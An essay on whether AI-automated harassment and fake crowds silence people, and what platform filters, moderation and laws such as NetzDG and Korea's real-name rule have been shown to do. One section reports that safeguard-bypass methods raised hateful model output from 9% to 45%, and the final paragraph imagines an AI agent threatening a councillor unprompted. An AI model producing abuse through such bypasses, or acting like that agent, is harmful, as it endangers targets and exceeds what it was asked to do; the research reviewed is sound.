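Someone still has to want these people silenced, and most have few enemies. The main exception would be an attacker who cares more about a subject than about any particular person, such as a company with a disputed project or a government that wants no criticism of a massacre. Such an attacker could use software to target everyone who mentioned the subject. Hazell's emails give some idea of the change, since producing them for 600 people took hardly more effort than for six.

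### What could cancel the extra volume

Filters may improve as abuse increases, because a large campaign gives a platform more examples to learn from. Suppose a target now receives 1,000 abusive messages a month and 20% get past the filters. If the number rose to 10,000 and only 2% got through, she would still see 200.

Disbelief could weaken the effect further, if people who are used to automated accounts come to assume that an abusive stranger is software.

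People might also get used to abuse. Strong habituation should have reduced self-censorship among women journalists between 2020 and 2025, but the UN Women survey found an increase.

Automation may also replace human abuse instead of adding to it. A harasser who writes 50 messages a week by hand may let a model write the same 50 and spend the saved time on something else. In that case, *N* and the number of added silenced days would both be zero.

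### Crowds that do not exist

Onlookers may fall silent because they think few people share their view, even if nobody threatens them. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) studied this on Reddit. The researchers used a language model to generate contentious topics for each of 12 political subreddits, and members confirmed that these were acceptable to discuss. Members then gave 439 responses about whether they would post their own opinions.

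Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time. They were about half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority, which implies posting rates of about 28% and 56%. They were also less likely to upvote a post that shared their opinion, so upvotes understated how much support that opinion had among members.

This gap may overstate how many people a faked majority could silence, because people who feel outnumbered may also differ in other ways, such as being less sure of their opinion. Zhao and colleagues also chose topics likely to divide each community. Morales and Samahita's experiment randomised what participants learned about other people. Each ten-point fall in the share of others who seemed willing to speak reduced participants' actual willingness by about one point.

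Suppose that 10,000 people hold an opinion, and fake accounts make speaking up for it look 20 percentage points less common than it is. At the rate in the experiment, about 200 of them would fall silent. If the fake accounts convinced all 10,000 that they were in the minority, and the whole Reddit gap were causal, 2,800 would. The experiment is the better guide because it randomised the information, but its participants read only one sentence, while people targeted by fake accounts might see their posts for months.

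Most people are still willing to speak when faced with a convincing false majority. *To Tweet or Not to Tweet (2020)* showed participants a falsified version of a Twitter debate about vaccines. Among those who saw a majority hostile to their view, 28.8% of vaccination supporters and 15.6% of opponents chose not to tweet. These figures include people who would have stayed silent anyway.

Simulations give more alarming results. In 2019 Björn Ross and colleagues simulated a network of people who speak or fall silent depending on the opinions around them, and added bots. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of the accounts could tip the apparent majority in two out of three cases. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks (2024)* describes simulations with up to 2.1 million people, in which a vocal minority could dominate the discussion. In another version, people came to agree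 in private while their public positions remained divided.

In these models, the effect of a small push can spread if people respond strongly to what their neighbours say. The researchers choose the strength of that response, so the models can't show whether real people respond that strongly. The correlation of 0.10 in the pooled studies of the spiral of silence suggests that most people respond weakly, in which case each round of silence would cause much less silence in the next.

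Fake crowds would probably work best in small places. If six people in a village forum support a new cycle path and four oppose it, three fake opponents are enough to reverse the apparent majority. Among 100,000 participants split the same way, it would take more than 20,000. One person could run three accounts by hand, so software matters mainly because it could do this in thousands of forums at once. But village residents may know each other, and would wonder who the three newcomers were.

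Removing more content, the usual defence against fake crowds, may also discourage real people from sharing minority opinions. Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to share such opinions in subreddits that removed more content. They had expected the opposite, because people there would have less reason to fear attack. People were more willing to share minority opinions in subreddits whose members they considered diverse. Both results are correlations, and communities with bitter disputes may need more moderation in the first place.

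### More production and no more influence

Renée DiResta, who used to study influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues that people often mistake a large operation for an effective one. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) points out that only 200 of the accounts were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the case. Her earlier analysis of six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US elections found that 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes.

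Language models do not obviously change this. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but says that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. The argument is strong for onlookers, which is a reason to assume in the estimate that only a small share notice a campaign.

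Influence on opinion is only one way to judge a campaign. Harassment doesn't depend on persuasion, and some propaganda doesn't either. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses research by Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who study Russian operations that try to change what people talk about more than what they believe. Their research tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from social media into Google searches.

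Some operations also reach many people. The 28,708 posts that DFRLab collected from the Moldovan network got more than 55 million views, an average of about 1,900 each, before platforms removed most of the accounts. People posted them by hand, mostly on TikTok, and DFRLab did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind or stopped anyone from speaking.

Attention is also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. The most successful of the 705,864 election tweets had 31,303 engagements, such as likes and replies, while most had no likes. If success is partly luck, an operator who posts ten times as much gets about ten times as many chances to succeed, even though the typical post still reaches nobody. If success depends on an established audience, as OpenAI concluded about the Rybar posts, extra volume would add very little. In that case, a few campaigns led by people who already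 had large followings could account for most of the onlookers silenced in a year.

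## What platform defences have been shown to do

A defence can reduce silencing by lowering any of the numbers in the estimate: how many more people attackers target, what share of them the abuse reaches, how likely those people are to withdraw and how long they stay quiet. Most evaluations measure other things, such as how much abuse disappeared or how abusers reacted. Only one of the evaluations in this table recorded what the people attacked did afterwards, and it measured their time online rather than their posts.

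| Defence | Input it could lower | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding offensive posts and comments | Chance that a target or onlooker withdraws | Visits and posts by ordinary users |
| Reporting hateful replies for removal | Chance that a target withdraws | Time attacked users spent on the platform |
| Detecting harassment in private messages | Chance that a target withdraws | Share of harassing messages caught |
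| Closing hateful communities | New people targeted | Whether members left, and how toxic the rest were |
| Deleting or rebuking sexist comments | Chance that an onlooker withdraws | Stated intention to take part |
| Replacing a personalised feed | Share of onlookers who notice | Toxic posts viewed and time on the app |
| Refusals by AI models | New people targeted | Share of answers that were hateful |

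### Hiding abuse from the target

Filters do little to reduce the share of targets who receive at least one message, because even a filter that catches 99% of messages has about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of stopping all 1,000 messages in a large campaign. Filters can still make a target less likely to withdraw by cutting the number of messages she sees.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports the two largest trials of filtering, both on Nextdoor. In the first, in 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it, and by then much of its audience had often already seen it. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%.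 But over the next 60 days, the 50,000 members with the filter visited and posted no more than the 50,000 without it, and they wrote as many offensive comments.

The second filter had little to remove, because even without it only about one post view in 1,750 and one comment view in 400 involved offensive material. People who rarely see abuse have little reason to behave differently when it disappears. The filter might matter much more to a councillor who receives mostly insults in reply, but the researchers did not analyse targets of harassment separately.

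An experiment on Twitter came closer to studying the targets of harassment. For *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021), Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful tweets, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The people who posted them did not change their behaviour. But when a hateful tweet was a reply, reporting it increased the time the attacked user spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%, as Jiménez-Durán explains in ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022).

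This is the best evidence that removing abuse keeps its targets on a platform. But the effect is surprisingly large for a small change and comes from only some of the tweets in the experiment, so the result should be replicated. The targets may also have spent the extra minutes reading rather than writing. However, Twitter did not remove every reported tweet, so the effect of an actual removal may be larger.

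### Recognising abuse written by software

Filters designed to catch insults written by people might miss those written by a language model. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts that six older models had written about 34 groups, such as women or Muslims. The best detector scored 0.864 on a scale where 1 means no missed hate and no false alarms. Perspective, the Google software used in the Wikipedia and Nextdoor studies, scored 0.878 on texts by GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on texts by GPT-4.

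The paper's other figures suggest that the drop came from false alarms rather than missed hate. Perspective correctly passed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. Given how many texts of each kind GPT-4 wrote, a score of 0.621 implies that Perspective caught about 98% of the hateful ones. GPT-4 put swear words in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and the detector often misclassified swearing as hate.

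The detector worked well on undisguised hateful text, but when Shen and colleagues altered texts to fool the detectors, nearly all of the texts got through. The test also covered insults to groups, not messages to a particular person. A polite note that mentions a woman's street and the time she leaves for work contains nothing that a hate speech detector is designed to flag.

Private messages are harder to judge because their meaning often depends on what came before. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) used an open-weight model from Meta to look for harassment in Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. The model read the previous 50 messages before judging each one. It caught 24 of 40 harassing messages and raised 109 false alarms among 7,485 harmless ones. An older classifier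 that read each message by itself caught 13 and raised 135 false alarms.

The model tended to miss indirect insults. People found the task difficult too. Two human labellers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and a third settled their disagreements. Because there were so few harassing messages, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 45% and 74%.

Fewer than one in five of the messages the model flagged were harassment, mainly because only 0.5% of all the messages were. That share would be much higher during a harassment campaign. Suppose a reporter receives 1,000 messages, half of them abusive. At the same error rates, the model would hold back 300 abusive messages and about seven harmless ones, so 98% of what it held would be abuse. This is a reason to let people switch on a strict filter when an attack begins, although in this example 200 abusive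 messages would still reach the reporter.

Abuse detectors wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment*, written with the free-expression group PEN America, cites research in which detectors wrongly classed African American English as hateful more often than standard American English. Early models built by Perspective's developers classed the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, until they were retrained on more positive examples. Speakers of African American English and gay people both receive a lot of abuse, so a filter meant to protect them could also delete what they write.

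Even a low error rate affects many people on a large platform. At the rate Lu and colleagues found, a platform that filtered a million harmless messages would wrongly flag about 15,000. Chen and Han's experiment on deletion suggested that such mistakes could themselves silence people. A mistake does less damage if the platform hides the message only from its target, because everyone else can still read it.

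### A spam folder for abuse

Consumer Reports and PEN America want platforms to treat abuse like spam, an idea they trace to the technology journalist Sarah Jeong. Software would move suspected abuse into a folder that the target controls. She could ignore the folder, review it herself or save some of the work by asking a friend to review it. Whoever reviewed it could release anything caught by mistake, block accounts or report threats. The folder would also preserve evidence.

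Squadbox, an MIT project from 2018, let friends screen a person's email. Block Party held back tweets from strangers, and TRFilter used Perspective to find abusive tweets sent to journalists. None of the three now works as originally intended. Defences run by outside companies depend on the platform's permission, and Block Party and TRFilter lost their access to Twitter's data when the company, by then called X, changed its terms and prices.

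Filters built into platforms have lasted longer. Twitch, a livestreaming site, told PEN America that 80% of its channels use its automatic filter and Shield Mode, up from 20% in 2022. Reddit said that 72% of its largest communities use its harassment filter. These figures show that people want filters, but they don't show whether anyone kept speaking because of one.

Platforms could test whether the folder reduces withdrawal by assigning it by lottery, as suggested earlier for screening services. If 20% of targets normally withdraw and the folder cuts that to 10%, a trial with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the folder cut withdrawal only to 15%, each group would need about 900 people for the same chance.

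Language models are now cheap enough to screen one person's messages, although Consumer Reports describes them as prohibitively expensive to train and run for this purpose. At the DeepSeek prices used in the estimate, screening 1,000 messages would cost about as little as writing them.

Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told Consumer Reports that some abuse does harm only if the target sees it, while other abuse does harm either way. An insult in an unopened folder hurts nobody, but posting someone's home address to thousands of strangers endangers them even if they never see the post, and an employer may believe an accusation that the target never saw. A genuine threat could also sit unread in the folder, so Consumer Reports recommends that the software flag particularly dangerous messages.

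### Reply limits and checks on new accounts

Some tools filter messages by sender rather than content. In 2021, Instagram began letting influencers limit replies from strangers and recent followers, and it opened the feature to everyone in 2024. TikTok can hide comments by people with no connection to the user. Better writing doesn't help an attacker get past these tools, so the tools could lower the share of targets reached in a way that text filters can't.

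Consumer Reports describes these tools but gives no figures on whether the people who use them keep posting. A columnist who uses them to hear only from followers loses corrections, tips from strangers and some of the support that might keep her writing. Newcomers to a discussion are the most likely to have their replies hidden, because they have few connections. The Wikipedia and Reddit studies suggest that being ignored or rejected discourages them. Reply limits also can't stop attackers from writing about the columnist elsewhere.

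Identity or payment checks work earlier, by making accounts more expensive. If each account cost about $9 instead of less than 50 cents, the lightly supervised automated campaign in the estimate would cost as much as the one written by hand. Automation would then save paid attackers no money to spend on new targets. Stolen accounts would weaken this effect, and the higher price would do little to deter a man who needs only two accounts to harass his former partner.

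Payment and identity records can endanger people who have good reasons to hide their names. A dissident who pays by card has to trust the platform, its staff and any government that can demand its files. Platforms could reduce this risk by requiring payment or proof of identity only from accounts that want to contact strangers, so that anyone could still publish under a pseudonym without leaving such a record.

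Requiring real names doesn't eliminate abuse. Nextdoor requires members to join with their real name and home address, and it still needed a filter for offensive posts. Such posts were rare there, but that may be partly because members are talking to their neighbours.

### Removing accounts and communities

Account removals raise an attacker's costs in the same way. In the estimate, removing all of a campaign's accounts every day made an automated campaign about as expensive as a manual one is today, which would eliminate almost all of the extra targets attributed to paid campaigns. The effect depends on how quickly accounts are removed, because an account that survives for a week can be used for harassment all week.

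Abusive accounts may be easier to spot when software runs them. According to Consumer Reports, accounts that send spam often send nothing else, while one study found that only 2.9% of the comments from abusive Reddit accounts were toxic. Human abusers also post about other topics, such as football and recipes. Fifty new accounts that write only to one reporter look more like spammers, at least until their operators learn to disguise them.

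Attackers can also get a platform to remove their targets' accounts, as the Chinese operators tried to do to Hui Bo. A platform that removes accounts faster, with fewer checks, will wrongly remove more of these targets' accounts.

Researchers have studied the removal of whole communities most closely on Reddit, which closed about 2,000 subreddits for hate speech in June 2020. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed regular members of the 15 most popular of these for seven months. Of 16,540 people who had also commented elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6% stopped commenting altogether. In almost every subreddit, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed.

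A later paper, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), compared members of the banned subreddits with regular users of three large subreddits that stayed open. Only 1.8% of the comparison users left Reddit, so the ban seems to have driven out about 14% of the banned subreddits' members. Among the members who stayed, toxicity fell by 4.1%, less than the 6.6% in the earlier paper, which had no comparison group.

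About 5% of the 16,540 members, or more than 800 people, became at least 70% more toxic. They did not become more active or attract more attention, so their overall influence seems to have been limited. But harassment doesn't require a large audience. If a few of them targeted particular critics, those critics could have been worse off even though Reddit as a whole became slightly more civil. Neither paper measured whether the people the banned communities had attacked spoke more afterwards.

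Many defences work by changing what abusive people do next. The Nextdoor paper cites a study of Facebook in which people wrote fewer rule-breaking comments after the company removed one and told them so, but not after it silently hid one. It also cites a Twitter trial in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply reduced the number they sent, both then and later. These methods rely on a person's reaction, so they would probably do little against automated campaigns unless they changed the operator's mind.

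### Changing what onlookers see

Moderators can reassure onlookers by responding to abuse where everyone can see it. In *Breaking the Silence*, Sasse and Grossklags (2023) asked 839 German speakers to imagine joining a Facebook group for their town. Two women had posted there, one looking for a room and the other for a nanny, and both had received sexist replies. The moderator either deleted the replies or left them up, and either rebuked the commenters publicly, contacted them privately or did neither.

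When the sexist replies stayed up, a public rebuke raised people's intention to take part by 0.55 standard deviations (about two-thirds of a point on a 0-to-5 scale), and a private message to the author raised it by 0.35. Deleting the replies also raised it, and a rebuke then had no additional effect. The researchers traced much of the increases to what people believed the group tolerated. Reich and Bachl proposed the same mechanism to explain how sexist comments do harm.

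The experiment measured intentions about an imaginary group. Every participant also saw either the sexist replies or a notice that a moderator had deleted something, so the experiment can't show whether moderation made people as willing to speak as they would have been without any sexism. Participants considered a public rebuke fairer when they could still read the comment it was about, but deletion made them feel slightly safer, so there may be a trade-off between fairness and safety.

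Public rebukes are probably better suited to a few sexist comments than to hundreds. When moderators deleted comments and also publicly rebuked the people who posted them, participants thought sexism was more common than when moderators only deleted the comments. A thread with hundreds of rebukes could convince newcomers that abuse is normal there, even if they never saw the abusive comments.

Changing what a feed promotes could lower the share of onlookers who notice a campaign. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian app similar to TikTok. The app showed two million users randomly chosen posts instead of the personalised feed, which six million others kept. Over a month, the first group viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, mostly attacks on Muslims, but spent 35% less time on the app.

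About half of the reduction came from people using the app less. They viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so the toxic share of what they saw fell by only about 15%. People who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw about half as many, and they reported spending more time on other apps. Those who had previously seen the fewest saw more than before, 13 a month instead of 10. This group might have included a Muslim user whose personalised feed had been leaving out such posts.

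An app could demote only abusive posts, which is more precise than a random feed. Platforms would still have a financial reason to hesitate, because hiding toxic posts in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also reduced the number of advertisements users saw. Those users' own posts also became less toxic, which did not happen on Nextdoor. Jiménez-Durán found that attacked users spent more time on Twitter when someone reported the abuse, which suggests a financial reason to act against it. A platform could keep both attacked users and other users by hiding abuse only from the person it targets, but onlookers would still see it.

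Outsiders often can't check whether demotion works. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* describes a dispute over hate speech on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, said that people were seeing less of it, while researchers found that users were posting more of it. Both could be true if X was demoting the posts, but only X has the data on how often people saw them, and it has not shared that data.

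Even a perfect feed would do little about direct abuse, which reaches its target through replies and private messages.

### Refusals and bans by AI developers

A model that refuses to write abuse could reduce the number of new targets by making automation less convenient. Shen and colleagues' data on six older models give some idea of how well refusals worked. Half of the plain requests called for negative text about a group, and the models gave hateful answers to 9% of all plain requests. When the researchers used known methods of getting round the safeguards, the figure rose to 45%.

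Across all the requests, including those designed to get round the safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 43%, compared with 18% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The share of answers that were hateful fell from 59% with GPT-3.5 to 17% with GPT-4. Training can reduce the amount of abuse a model will write, though a determined person could still have collected hundreds of hateful texts from GPT-4.

Refusals probably work best against people acting on impulse, who may give up when a chatbot won't help them write a cruel message. An organisation with staff and a budget can carry on without the model that refused, as the campaign against Takaichi showed. Bans have the same weakness, because each one cuts off only a single developer's tools.

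Open-weight models leave platforms and targets to stop abuse on their own. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist 4chan message board. Bots running it published 15,000 posts in a day, about a tenth of everything posted there. No outside developer could refuse to generate the posts, because the person running the bots had also trained the model.

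## What laws have been shown to do

A law can reach people whom filters and bans cannot stop, such as someone running an open-weight model at home. It can also silence innocent people who fear breaking it. Researchers have measured parts of this trade-off, but none of the studies below compared what targets of harassment posted before and after a law took effect.

### What people say a law would do to them

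Courts have worried mostly that the law itself will chill speech. Penney cites *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a man sued AOL for failing to promptly remove defamatory posts about him. The court ruled for AOL, reasoning that liability for users' posts would chill speech. In 2015 a Canadian judge struck down Nova Scotia's cyberbullying law for restricting expression too broadly. The judge weighed the bullies' freedom of speech against the victims' reputation and well-being, but did not consider the victims' own speech.

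To test whether a law against online harassment could help people speak more freely, Penney and Citron asked 1,296 US internet users to imagine one with tough civil and criminal penalties for posting anything online with the intent to harass or intimidate someone. Most said the law would either make no difference to them or make them more active. That share was 87% for time spent online, 67% for sharing their own work, 62% for writing about certain topics and 56% for contributing to social networks.

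Penney concludes that the law would chill little speech, but these percentages combine people who would speak more with people who would carry on as before. They also leave 38% who would apparently be less likely to write about certain topics and 44% who would be less likely to contribute to social networks, which are large shares for a law that punishes only deliberate harassment.

Women's responses to the law were more positive than men's for time spent online, sharing their work and contributing to social networks. Penney does not report the same result for writing about certain topics, which is the activity targets most often give up. The gap between women and men could also arise because the law discouraged fewer women than men, without making women as a group more active.

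Penney explains that a law can influence people through what they take it to mean, as well as through the penalty it threatens. People learned from smoking bans that others disapproved of smoking, and women could learn from a harassment law that society wants to hear from them. Because this effect depends on how people interpret the law, Penney argues that the survey answers are direct evidence of it. The answers are evidence that some women would feel encouraged, but they don't establish whether those women would then post more, which may depend on whether the police enforce the law.

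A 2025 survey of 548 people in the UK suggested that laws may also discourage speech. People who worried more about government punishment for their political views were less willing to speak out online. The researchers blamed vague rules on "legal but harmful" speech in the Online Safety Act of 2023, but ministers had dropped the duties on such speech between adults before Parliament passed the Act. If people fear a rule that doesn't exist, clearer information would help more than a new law.

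The link with worry was also weak. On a five-point scale, people were 0.11 points less willing to speak for each extra point of worry, so the most worried would be 0.44 points less willing than the least worried. Women were 0.50 points less willing to speak than men, although they worried about the consequences almost equally (2.65 against 2.61). Fear of punishment therefore explains very little of that gap. Harassment might explain more, but the published results don't include a test of this.

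A survey taken at one point in time can show that worried people speak less, but not that the Act made them worried, because nobody asked the same questions before the Act. Some people may be cautious about everything, including the government and social media. The researchers also recruited through social media, so they would have missed people who had already left.

### Germany's fines for platforms

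Germany provides better evidence because researchers have records from before and after its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). From January 2018, platforms with more than two million users in Germany had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and had seven days for harder cases. They could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures, but not for a single wrong decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the law.

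NetzDG seems to have reduced hateful tweets a little. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) studied 1,337 Twitter users who followed right-wing populist parties in Germany or Austria, and compared tweets about migration and religion by users in Germany with those by users elsewhere. Original hateful tweets fell by 10%, or about one fewer insulting tweet per user every two months.

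A second study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), examined tweets about refugees. It found that toxicity fell by 19% among users who had been in the most toxic quarter before the law, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD. The 5% figure is more reliable, because people chosen for their unusually toxic tweets tend to post milder ones later, whether or not a law has changed.

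In both studies, the researchers could not count hateful tweets that Twitter had already removed, so they could not separate the effect of deletion from that of users' self-restraint. The difference matters less to a target if Twitter removed the tweet before she read it.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%. They compared those platforms with others that the law did not cover, in Germany and other Western countries. They suggest that hate had kept some people away. The increase is the best evidence so far that a law against abuse can bring people into a conversation, but the figure counts visitors, who may only have read what others wrote. The researchers saw no sign that users were avoiding controversial political issues.

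The law may have reduced violence as well. Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than expected from a weighted average of other countries. Attacks on refugees by groups fell twice as much as attacks by one person, while attitudes to refugees did not improve. The researchers infer that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. It might disrupt a volunteer harassment campaign in the same way, but someone using a language model doesn't need to recruit volunteers.

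The largest study of self-censorship under NetzDG, by Maaß and colleagues, covered more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and media outlets. As Festic and colleagues summarise it, the share of comments deleted rose slightly in the two months after the law took effect, and neither the number of comments nor their tone suggested further self-censorship. Some people could still have left while others joined, keeping the total steady. People who comment on a party's page are also unusually willing to argue, so they may be among the last to stop commenting.

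### Deleting too much and too little

Critics say that fines push platforms to delete lawful posts. The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube were lawful. However, as Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* acknowledges, the researchers could not tell whether the platforms, the page owners or the users themselves had deleted them. Platforms also ban plenty of lawful material under their own rules, so the figures don't show how many comments were deleted because of a law.

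Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019) gives removal rates for reported posts of 21.2% on Facebook and 10.8% on Twitter. These rates show that the platforms didn't automatically delete whatever people reported under NetzDG, but not whether they removed the right posts.

In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) obtained moderation decisions from a medium-sized German platform with about 720,000 posts a month. By the researchers' reading of the law, the platform's moderators often misapplied it, removing lawful posts they believed were illegal and leaving illegal ones up. They recommend legal training and more time for each decision, but a large volume of automated abuse would leave moderators with less time.

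A law that threatens speakers themselves can silence far more people. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) examined 7 million tweets by users in Hong Kong, where a national security law took effect in 2020. These users were more than twice as likely as a comparison group to delete old posts, and over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts. They also posted less about subjects that China censors on the mainland, and the decline was still growing.

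The survey of Hong Kong residents described earlier found no direct fall in expression, perhaps because the most frightened people did not answer. The Hong Kong and German laws differ too much for a clean comparison. The Hong Kong law carries prison sentences and is backed by an authoritarian government, while the German law fined companies in a country with independent courts. Still, the contrast fits Penney's view that an uncertain, personal threat from someone powerful chills speech most.

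### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on its largest websites. They could still display a pseudonym, but the authorities could trace it. The rule covered 37 sites at first and 153 from 2009.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, searched posts on two discussion forums for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. On the forum where people used pseudonyms, a smaller share of posts contained such language after the law. The decline came from frequent posters, with no similar decline among occasional ones. They found no link between the law and how many people took part. But the slanderous expressions included a vulgar nickname for the president, so some of the apparent drop in abuse may have been a drop in political mockery, the kind of speech critics feared the law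 would chill.

Mandatory identity checks did worse in a later study. Some news sites had already dropped the checks before the April 2012 general election because the government had announced their repeal. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared comments on 26 sites and found that mandatory checks did not reduce insults and may have increased them. People who chose to comment through their social media accounts were less abusive, perhaps because their friends might see the comments, or because polite people are more willing to show who they are.

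South Korea's regulator found that the real-name rule had cut malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). Poynter also reports that hackers flooded Korean sites, presumably looking for identity data. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously ended the rule. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the eight judges said the rule discouraged dissent because people feared punishment. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the court also rejected identity checks on news sites during election campaigns.

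Korean lawmakers were trying to restrain rude people, not software. An identity rule might work better against automated crowds than it did against swearing, for the reason given earlier for account checks. But the hackers' interest in Korean sites suggests that stored identity data would also attract criminals.

### What newer laws cover

According to a World Bank figure in UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*, fewer than 40% of countries have laws that protect women from cyber harassment or cyberstalking. About 1.8 billion women and girls have no such protection. Even recent laws in the United States and Europe leave gaps that harassers could exploit with software.

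| Law | Text written by a model | Many individually mild messages | Attacker abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | No, only intimate images | No | Platforms must remove the image |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Yes | Yes, if they add up to harassment | Platforms must act, but arrest is unlikely |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024) | Yes, if a person is responsible | Only if threatening or insulting | Arrest is unlikely |
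| EU AI Act (2024) | Requires labels but doesn't ban abuse | No | Covers companies that supply AI in the EU |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. In the UN Women survey, 12% of the women had had personal images shared without their consent, while 70% had experienced some kind of online violence. The Act therefore addresses some of the cruellest abuse but not most abuse. Someone who received a thousand written threats would have to rely on older laws against threats and stalking.

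Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, expressly including content from bots. It covers harassment under a 1997 law, an offence that requires conduct on at least two occasions. No single message has to be a threat, so in principle many mild messages could qualify. But a moderator who sees one polite message from each of 50 accounts has to work out that the same person sent them all.

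NetzDG had a similar weakness. *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech* argues that much hate escaped deletion because platforms had to act only when users complained about particular posts. Under such a system, a target could report 1,000 messages and a platform could correctly reject every report because each message was lawful on its own. A better rule would let the target submit a single report covering the whole pattern of messages.

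The EU directive, which member states must write into national law by June 2027, makes several kinds of cyber harassment a crime. One is joining with other people to threaten or insult someone publicly, in a way likely to cause serious psychological harm. Read literally, this offence would cover 50 volunteers but not one man using software to run 50 fake accounts, because he has not joined with anyone. Prosecutors could still use the directive's separate offence of repeated threats, but that doesn't cover insults. National parliaments can close the gap, because the directive sets only minimum rules.

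Labelling rules would do little against harassers. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and to design chatbots that tell people they are talking to an AI. But someone who runs an open-weight model privately can remove the marks, and the Act's duties for users don't cover personal, non-professional activity. California's 2019 bot law forbids hiding that an account is automated, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote.

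None of these laws makes it easy to punish someone in another country, so they work against foreign attackers mainly by making platforms act. Britain can fine a foreign platform that ignores illegal posts, but it can't send police to China to arrest an officer who is harassing a dissident in London.

### What happens when targets go to the police

In the UN Women survey, the share of women journalists who had reported online violence to the police rose from 11% in 2020 to 22% in 2025, and the share who had taken legal action rose from 8% to 14%. Among human rights defenders and activists, a group that includes lawyers, 30% had gone to the police and 19% had taken legal action.

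Posetti and colleagues found that only 10% of the women who reported abuse to the police said their report had led to charges. A quarter of the women surveyed had gone to the police, so about 2.5% of everyone surveyed, or 3.6% of those who had experienced online violence, said charges had followed. The brief doesn't give the outcome of the legal actions, some of which were against platforms or employers rather than abusers.

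Of the women who went to the police, 27% said officers were reluctant or refused to investigate, and 24% felt officers blamed them. A French activist described a campaign so severe that a government minister reported it to the prosecutor. The activist also filed a documented complaint, which the authorities dismissed without investigating.

Some police responses helped harassers silence their targets. Another 24% said the police made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or taking a less visible role at work. Training officers not to give this advice would cost less than most new laws.

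Women whose complaints failed may have been more likely to answer the survey. But even if the true rate of charges were three times as high, nine in ten targets would still see no charges. Research on deterrence suggests that punishment needs to be nearly certain, and a one-in-ten chance of charges is far from that.

A small risk of a fine could still deter paid attackers, now that automation has made everything else cheap for them. If an attacker had a 3% chance of a $5,000 fine for each target, the expected fine would be $150, about three times the $51 estimated for a lightly supervised campaign. The $5,000 fine is invented, and the calculation works only for attackers whom the police can reach. It also assumes that attackers think about the risk, which someone obsessed with a former partner may not.

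### Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to get a councillor to drop her opposition to a building project, and the agent threatens her without being told to. To convict him, prosecutors would have to connect the agent's accounts to him and show what he knew or intended. Laws against threats and harassment generally assume that the person who chose to send a message knew what was in it, which may not be true when an agent writes and sends it.

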